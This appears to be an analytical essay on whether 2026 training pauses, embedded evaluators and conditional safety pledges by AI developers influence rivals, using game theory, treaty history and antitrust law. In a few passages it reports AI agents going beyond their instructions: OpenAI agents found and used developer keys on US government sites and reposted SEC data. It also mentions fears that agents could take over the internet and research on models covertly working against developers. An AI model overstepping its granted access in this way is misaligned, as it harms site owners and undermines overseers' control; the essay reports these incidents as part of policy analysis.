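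Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that its safety standards are too low to make up for this. He also cites Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. The disagreement depends mainly on how much weaker the effect would be, which nobody has measured. If researchers and customers would listen to Anthropic almost as much in second place, it could keep most of its influence on safety while putting less pressure on its competitors.

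### Two pauses in the summer of 2026

A developer can copy a rival's document or safeguard and still train its next model. In August 2026, the public learned that two leading developers had given up some training time.

OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had paused some of its most advanced reinforcement learning for two weeks. Three days later, Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, asked what would make Anthropic do the same. On 31 August, Anthropic said that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and had since resumed most of the work.

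Anthropic's pause probably wasn't a response to OpenAI's announcement of 18 August. If the pause had lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, it must have begun before that announcement or very soon after. Anthropic could have known about the restrictions on Astra that OpenAI announced on 7 August, but it attributed the pause to its own incidents. It described the pause as pacing within a company, which it distinguished from pacing across the field.

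Both companies were also under pressure from their staff and the government. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

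Anthropic had also slowed some of its work earlier in the year, when no competitor had set an example. In April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new product features. Anthropic did not describe any of this publicly until August, so competitors had no announcement to respond to in April.

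Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Competitors can't plan around a pause if they learn of it only after it has ended.

### A promise that others echoed within hours

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company had not yet done this when he announced it. He also called on governments to require the same of other developers. His reasons were that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, and that he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet.

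Anthropic gave up some secrecy but did not slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". METR's staff had already been working at Anthropic for a month, which made the promise easier to keep. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive the new access.

Other companies' leaders responded quickly. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, links to posts on X in which Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called for embedded evaluators. Based on the times encoded in the posts' ID numbers, Musk's post followed Amodei's by about an hour, Altman's by two and a half hours, Hassabis's by nine and Nadella's by about thirty.

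All five leaders said they favoured outside evaluators within thirty hours, which is the best evidence that a public pledge by one developer changed what others said. General alarm about AI could explain why they agreed, but not why they spoke so close together. They may have talked in private beforehand, in which case Amodei's post was the first part of a joint announcement and did not prompt the other statements.

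Rivals' actions came more slowly than their promises. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, two months after Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Each assessor gets the access it needs for its assessment. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

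Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought these terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which several companies had signed since Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge. The accord is therefore another possible explanation for the agreements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

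Disclosure also spread the other way. OpenAI had published perplexity figures for its models by 28 November, a few days before Anthropic did. A company may find it easier to match a rival's openness than its restraint, because openness takes little computing power and silence makes a company look as if it has something to hide.

### OpenAI's pause in September

On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, they found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, which turned out to be public. In another, they took public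 information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again as other problems emerged. By 23 October it was training again, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI gave up as much as four weeks of training on its most advanced models. Competitors learned of the pause around the time it began, but not how long it would last.

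No other leading developer is known to have paused training in response to OpenAI's pause. Google only withheld a finished model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public that month. METR's staff were inside Anthropic throughout the pause, and their published findings do not suggest a slowdown there. However, they were not looking for a change over four weeks and could have missed a brief one.

Competitors had little reason to follow. The incidents involved OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI had to fix its own systems before it could safely continue. Asked about AI dangers that week, Donald Trump said the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". A competitor that kept training would probably have expected no government penalty and some gain from OpenAI's lost time.

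### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic was the next to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, before reinforcement learning improves its skills. Anthropic wanted the time to better secure its model weights and to improve its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as their developers intend.

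*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff off the teams that make its models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) says that Anthropic had also paused model launches and would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic was prepared to postpone the pretraining further if necessary.

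Anthropic announced the delay after deciding on it but well before it ended, so competitors still had time to respond. The announcement came only eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes the share sale as the largest on record, with proceeds of $81 billion. Heath had written of OpenAI's pause in August that the market would probably have reacted strongly if the company had been public, a risk that Anthropic, as a public company, took.

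Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. That distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses and from Anthropic's own in the summer. It was not obviously a response to OpenAI's restraint either, since OpenAI had resumed training more than five weeks earlier. But a commenter discussing StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn because of its safety problems. Anthropic could wait more easily if its main competitor had fallen behind schedule.

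OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on the same day but did not announce a delay. No competitor was known to have matched Anthropic's delay by 5 December, though five days is too short to conclude that none will.

### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, six weeks is almost half of it.

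*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate of the effect on safety. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, modeled the delay in its simulation of AI progress by starting one pretraining run six weeks later while the rest of Anthropic's research and development continued. Dangerous capabilities then arrived a median of only two to three days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

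A six-week delay can have such a small effect because a pretraining run is only one source of progress. In the meantime, researchers can still test new methods, improve existing models through reinforcement learning and use those models to write code. The delayed run may benefit from some of this work. By this estimate, each day that Anthropic delays pretraining postpones the danger by only about an hour or two.

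The 14-day wait looks more useful in the same model because it would apply repeatedly. If it remained in force throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these figures are uncertain.

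Amodei and Lifland are partly measuring different things. A developer that releases a model six weeks late may lose a lot of business even if its research has hardly slowed. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up much less than six weeks of its technical lead. Its competitors would then have gained little and would have little evidence that Anthropic was willing to make a large sacrifice.

Another commenter asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. A third replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake because the delay was so public. An evaluator could check by comparing Anthropic's earlier plans with how it used its chips in November and December. Outsiders still lack part of this evidence because Anthropic called off METR's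 check of its computing power.

### What would show that one developer slowed another?

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down one after the other in 2026, but this is weak evidence that one influenced the other, because shared events probably prompted both slowdowns. Both companies had agents break out of control that summer. Staff at both signed the same letter, and the government restricted both companies' models.

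A few cases of one developer slowing down after another are weak evidence that pauses influence competitors. Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of slowing down within two months of a competitor's pause if pauses influence competitors, and a 40% chance if they don't and shared alarm is the only cause. Someone who starts out thinking influence is 50% likely should raise that to 60% after one case and to 77% after three independent cases, since 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) ≈ 0.77. But the cases of 2026 were not independent, and if one set of incidents prompted all of them, three cases provide little more evidence than one.

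Secrecy makes the record even less reliable. Anthropic's freeze in April shows that a developer can slow part of its work for a month without telling anyone, and a developer that speeds up when a competitor pauses has even less reason to announce it. Public announcements will therefore tend to make restraint look more common than it is, and may leave out the most important responses.

Stronger evidence would come from a pause whose cause affected only one developer, such as a flaw in its data centre. The developer would announce the length of the pause in advance, at a time without a major incident or new law. Evaluators inside several competing companies would already know when each planned to start its next large training run and how much computing power it would use. They could then see whether those plans changed after the announcement and changed back when the pause ended. Competitors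 that had reason to doubt the announcement should respond less than those that believed it. Minutes of the meetings where managers changed their plans would also help, especially if they recorded what the company would otherwise have done.

Anthropic's delay is closer to this than the earlier pauses, because no incident caused it and competitors knew it would last until at least January. But a new US Congress takes office that month and calls for restrictions on AI are growing, so a competitor that postponed a training run in February might be trying to please lawmakers. A postponement in December, by a competitor that could show it had been ready to start, would be better evidence that Anthropic's delay had influenced the competitor's decision.

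## Does a pledge work better if it depends on what rivals do?

A developer that names a threshold for its own models gives its rivals no reason to hold back. A pledge that depends on what those rivals do might give them one. In Myerson's example, a binding promise to be friendly if the other player was friendly raised both players' payoffs from 20 to 30.

OpenAI made an early pledge of this kind in its 2018 Charter. According to AGORA, it promised to assist a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI, instead of competing with it. The Charter's typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would be a large reward for a careful rival, which would no longer have to race OpenAI during the last and most dangerous stage of development. But a rival would qualify only if it was close to AGI, so the pledge rewards speed as well as care. OpenAI also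 decides which projects count as safety-conscious.

### Anthropic's promises to match

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an appendix on competitors that covers three situations. Anthropic calls the appendix "necessarily high-level and limited". A "highly capable" model there is one that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
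|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and clear evidence indicates that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence indicates that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
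| Strong evidence indicates that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to do as well | Not necessarily |

The promise to delay while in the lead depends on how far behind competitors are, but it doesn't reward them for being careful. The delay makes it easier for a competitor to catch up, and it ends when one does.

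The promise to match careful competitors is much closer to Myerson's. It also gives competitors a reason to make their safety work visible, since Anthropic has to match only what it has strong evidence of. Its weakness is that it applies only if every competitor is careful, so one careless company can remove the reward for all the others. Suppose a competitor gets 1 if it races, 3 if it restrains itself and Anthropic does too, and 0 if it restrains itself alone. Restraint is then worthwhile only if Anthropic is more than one-third likely to match it. If three other companies also have to prove that they are careful, and each has a 60% chance of doing so, the chance that all three succeed is only 22%. At 70% each, it is 34%, barely above the threshold.

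The promise to adopt better safeguards could make it less risky for another company to adopt them first. A company considering whether to spend 5% more to run its models safely may worry that its competitors won't. If they were sure to follow, its disadvantage would be temporary. But Anthropic promises only to make an effort, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that the effort was too small.

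None of these promises would punish a competitor. If one drops its safeguards, Anthropic no longer has to match them and may carry on, which it would probably want to do anyway. The appendix also does not require a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for not binding itself alone. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not commit to one.

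Anthropic can also continue when it is in doubt, because both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors. It expects that it will often lack enough information. If four competitors were each 90% likely to have adequate protections, the chance that all four did would be about 66%, which few people would call strong evidence. When Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November, Amodei presented the company's new measures as voluntary and unilateral. With OpenAI at most months behind, Anthropic would have struggled to find clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model.

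### Is OpenAI's clause a threat?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a competitor develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admit that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's, with evidence that they are.

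Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. A critic could call it permission to lower safety standards to match the least careful company. A defender could call it a deterrent, because a careless company would lose part of its advantage.

Suppose full safeguards cost OpenAI and a competitor 10 each, and the competitor cuts its spending to 2, gaining a cost advantage of 8. OpenAI invokes the clause and cuts its own spending to 3. The competitor's advantage shrinks to 1, but it has also saved 8, so it is better off than before it cut its safeguards. Because the clause requires OpenAI to stay stricter than the competitor, OpenAI can't remove the whole advantage, and the clause cannot deter the cut unless customers or governments also punish the competitor.

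OpenAI would also save 7 by relaxing its safeguards, whereas a threat is a response that its maker would rather not carry out. The clause lets OpenAI out of its pledge and gives rivals only a mild warning. It resembles the statement of a firm, in Schelling's example, that it will cut its price if a competitor does, which only communicates the firm's incentives.

The conditions prevent the worst kind of spiral. Two companies with the same clause could not push each other down step by step, because neither could use it to go below the other. But both could sink almost to the level of a third company that ignored safety, each arguing that its own change added little to the danger. If a careless model created a 10% risk of a serious attack and each company's relaxation added half a percentage point, five companies could add 2.5 points without any of them making what it considered a meaningful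 difference.

OpenAI's public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a competitor that releases a dangerous system, but the framework itself also covers one that develops such a system without releasing it. Outsiders could usually confirm a release but not the existence of a secret model. The framework also allows the same result less visibly. When OpenAI's safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any deployment, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, so another company's carelessness might influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI announcing that it had invoked the clause.

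### When each waits for the other

Suppose two developers both adopt the rule "I will restrain myself if and only if you do." They both follow the rule whether they both restrain themselves or both race, so the rule doesn't determine which they do. Since AI developers are already racing, two sincere promises to match could leave them racing indefinitely.

One remedy is for one party to restrain itself first. President John F. Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy's pledge was conditional, but it began with the restraint he wanted rivals to match. Rivals can also match a return to testing. The Soviet Union ended an earlier moratorium by resuming tests in September 1961, and the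 United States followed within weeks.

Kennedy had advantages that an AI developer lacks. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, and a country that stopped them could still test underground. An AI developer could still copy his approach by pausing briefly and extending the pause only if named competitors joined. It would risk a few weeks of progress instead of its position in the field.

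*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, offers a logical remedy. It breaks the circle by making each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment, not on the other's eventual conduct. Each player chooses a rule for acting, called a commitment device, from a fixed list. The two chosen devices together determine what both players do, so neither has to wait to see how the other behaves.

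In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two developers get 3 each if both restrain themselves and 1 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose each developer can choose the device "Restrain if the other has chosen this same device, and otherwise race." If both choose it, both restrain themselves and get 3. A developer that switches to racing makes the other race too, so it gets 1 instead of 3. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, even though racing is always better for each developer in the original game.

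More generally, the theorem proves that suitable devices in a two-player game can support any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. Each developer here can guarantee itself 1. The possible bargains include 3 each, but also a lottery with equal chances that both developers restrain themselves or that only the first does, which gives the first an average of 1.5 and the second 3.5. Mutual racing also remains possible. The theorem shows that good outcomes are available, but not how the players would reach one.

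The matching device gets 3 against itself, 4 against unconditional restraint and 1 against unconditional racing. Plain racing gets 1, 4 and 1 against the same policies. This favours the good outcome, because a developer that expects its competitor to choose one of these three policies loses nothing by adopting the device instead of racing, and gains 2 if the competitor adopts it too.

The published policies of AI companies are not yet devices in this sense. Anthropic's promise to match depends on its competitors' protections, not on whether they have made the same promise. Anthropic can also amend that promise with immediate effect. A device has to carry out its rule after the other side has relied on it, which in practice requires a contract, a law or an outsider who controls something the company needs.

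### Contracts that wait for a quorum

An assurance contract is a practical version of this idea. It binds its signatories only once enough of them have signed. A developer can sign without fearing that it will be the only one to slow down. With the payoffs above, and a contract that takes effect only if both developers sign, one developer's choices look like this:

| | The other signs | The other refuses |
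|---|---|---|
| Sign an unconditional pledge | 3 | 0 |
| Sign an assurance contract | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse to sign | 1 | 1 |

The first row assumes that the other developer's signature binds it whatever its rival does. In the second and third rows, both developers race unless both have signed. Signing the assurance contract is never worse than refusing, and it is better if the other signs. In the stag hunt, where distrust is the only obstacle, this might be enough. The contract also works in the prisoner's dilemma if it is enforceable, because a developer that refuses to sign cannot benefit from the other's restraint.

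A developer that expects the other to refuse may still not bother to sign. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) proposed that the organiser pay those who signed if the contract attracts too few signatures. If the payment were worth 0.1 here, a developer would get 1.1 by signing when the other refused, compared with 1 by also refusing. Signing would then be the better choice whatever the other did. If everybody reasons this way, the contract succeeds and the organiser pays nothing. A government or a foundation could make such an offer to AI developers, although the payment would have to cover their legal and management costs.

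Larger groups make the quorum harder to choose. If every developer must sign, nobody can gain by staying out, but any one of them can block the contract or demand a special favour for joining. If eight out of ten are enough, two can race while the others hold back, and every developer would like to be one of those two. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required ratification by at least eleven parties representing two thirds of world consumption. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. An AI contract could similarly base its quorum on share of computing power instead of number of companies, and its signatories would need some way to penalize developers that refused to join.

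### What sanctions add

Such a contract works only as well as it is enforced. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) models this using evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy strategies that have done well instead of working out the best one in advance. In the model, developers race towards a prize and can take safety precautions or skip them to go faster.

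The best policy in the model depends on the risk. When the risk is high, careful developers do better and caution spreads without help. When it is low, society gains more from speed than it loses from accidents. At intermediate risk, society would be better off with caution, but careless developers win the race and others copy them. A regulator that punished every careless developer would help at intermediate risk but do harm at low risk by slowing useful innovation.

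Han and colleagues let developers decide whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, and punished only those that signed and broke it. This led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the scenarios they considered, whether the other developers or an institution imposed the sanctions. Developers could leave harmless technologies out of their agreements, and the threat of sanctions made the agreements they did sign credible.

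The model is a good argument for punishing broken promises rather than just collecting promises. But it assumes that someone will detect and punish a breach, and AI developers have not arranged for that. It also assumes that the danger falls on the developer that takes the risk. When a disaster would hurt everybody, a developer has another reason to stay out of an agreement and let others be careful.

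### A pause with inspectors

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model centred on detection to examine a pause agreed by two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and each pays to monitor the other. Either could cheat by advancing in secret, but the other country restarts its own development if it finds out in time.

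A country needs no special commitment to resume once it discovers that its rival is cheating. At least with the payoffs Gan assumes, it gains more by recovering its position than it loses through the extra cost and danger. "If you cheat, I will resume" is therefore a warning in Schelling's sense, which is easier to believe than a threat.

The time available to respond is crucial. If the leader halts and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six. At the start, 81% of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and that source runs out as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, doubling every six months in the model, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. After a two-year pause, the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

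A shorter response time requires more monitoring. Once the follower can catch up in less than 6.89 months, deterring it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's main example, the agreement reaches this point after 18.9 months. Several changes would move the date:

| Change to the example | How long voluntary cooperation remains possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
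| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Even 31.8 months is little more than half of the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to stop in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario, and the monitoring cost includes only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, so good inspection makes a pause possible but doesn't ensure that the countries will choose it.

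In the model, closely matched competitors would find a pause harder to maintain. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so they would need frequent checks from the first day.

### Who could punish a careless developer?

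A developer has few good ways to punish another. It can race harder, but that costs money and adds to the danger. It can criticise the other company in public or hire its staff, but it might do both anyway. A company that sells computing power could cut off a careless customer. Google, for example, supplies computing power to Anthropic, but it would lose revenue by stopping, and Anthropic could look for another supplier.

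Governments have stronger means of restraining a developer than its rivals do. They can fine it, block a release or restrict its supply of chips without giving up a place in the race themselves. In the summer of 2026, American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. But a government cannot fine a developer in a rival country, so it would have to act against that country instead.

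Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can deter each other by threatening sabotage. If one state seemed about to dominate through AI, its rivals could secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its data centres with malicious software or, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

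A state that believed its survival was at stake might want to carry out such an attack anyway, which would make its statement a warning. But if the attack could start a war with a nuclear power, the state might prefer to accept the risk from the rival's AI. Its statement would then be a threat, and it would need to convince the rival that it would really attack.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A country with protected nuclear missiles can wait for an attack and still retaliate, whereas a saboteur must strike before the rival succeeds. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states may be unable to observe a rival's progress reliably. They could miss a real breakthrough or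 launch an attack because of a false alarm. After months inside Anthropic, METR could not settle whether the company had doubled its rate of progress, so a foreign intelligence service would probably do worse.

### The agreements proposed in 2026

Developers have asked for common rules more often as their models have improved. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* proposed that frontier labs agree on shared safety principles. Then, on 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

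The companies' first joint agreement that autumn was much more modest. On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as present at the meeting.

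Because the companies signed the accord together, none had to go first. But they promised to check their own work, not to slow it down. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

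The accord could still help bring about something stronger. Amodei writes that it advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and OpenAI later cited the accord when signing agreements with outside assessors. A pause would need such evaluators in place before it began. Open Magazine reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding. A company that broke its promises would then face a penalty regardless of what its competitors did.

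OpenAI's proposal of 30 November goes further, because it would limit how capable the models may become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports its two principles, that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

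Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a technology that his own company builds. OpenAI's answer is that cautious developers need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. That is reasonable, but it calls for a conditional promise, which OpenAI did not make. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. If it had promised to observe a particular limit once Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the same text, those companies would have had something to accept or refuse.

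Amodei's proposal of the same day relies on law instead. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. A law can end mutual waiting by changing everyone's payoffs at once. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of 1.5 that was sure to be imposed would reduce the payoff from racing to 2.5 against a restrained competitor and −0.5 against a racing one. Restraint would still yield 3 and 0 respectively, so each developer would hold back regardless of what it expected the other to do.

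Foreign developers are the main difficulty. Gan tested a rule that makes the leading country wait before using new models for research, similar to the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei suggests. When the follower kept racing, the rule lowered the risk of a catastrophe caused by the leader but raised the risk for the world, because it slowed the leader late in the process, when the follower could catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. This result comes from one calibrated scenario and is not a forecast, but it supports Amodei's view that domestic rules should be combined with chip export controls and coordination with China.

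Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since leading companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to developers with enormous amounts of computing power.

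### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Competition law complicates any pact among the companies. On 18 September 2026, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

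American law allows companies to reach the same decision separately. The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one. But private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their damages, so even a doubtful case may make company lawyers cautious.

The precise, conditional promises that game theory recommends carry more legal risk than vague ones. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon booklets, of inviting its main competitor to collude. On a call with investors, its chief executive had said Valassis would stop fighting for the competitor's customers if the competitor did the same. Valassis settled. An AI company that announced "We will stop training if OpenAI does" would be making a similar offer, although for a very different purpose.

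A good purpose may not be enough to defend an agreement between rivals under antitrust law. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. An agreement on how to test models or report accidents would be easier to defend than one on how fast to develop them, because it doesn't have to reduce what customers can buy.

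Companies may, however, jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them all, so Amodei's proposal is legally safer than OpenAI's call for the labs to agree among themselves. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular arrangement. Developers could submit the text of a conditional pause for this review, though a favourable answer would not stop private customers from suing.
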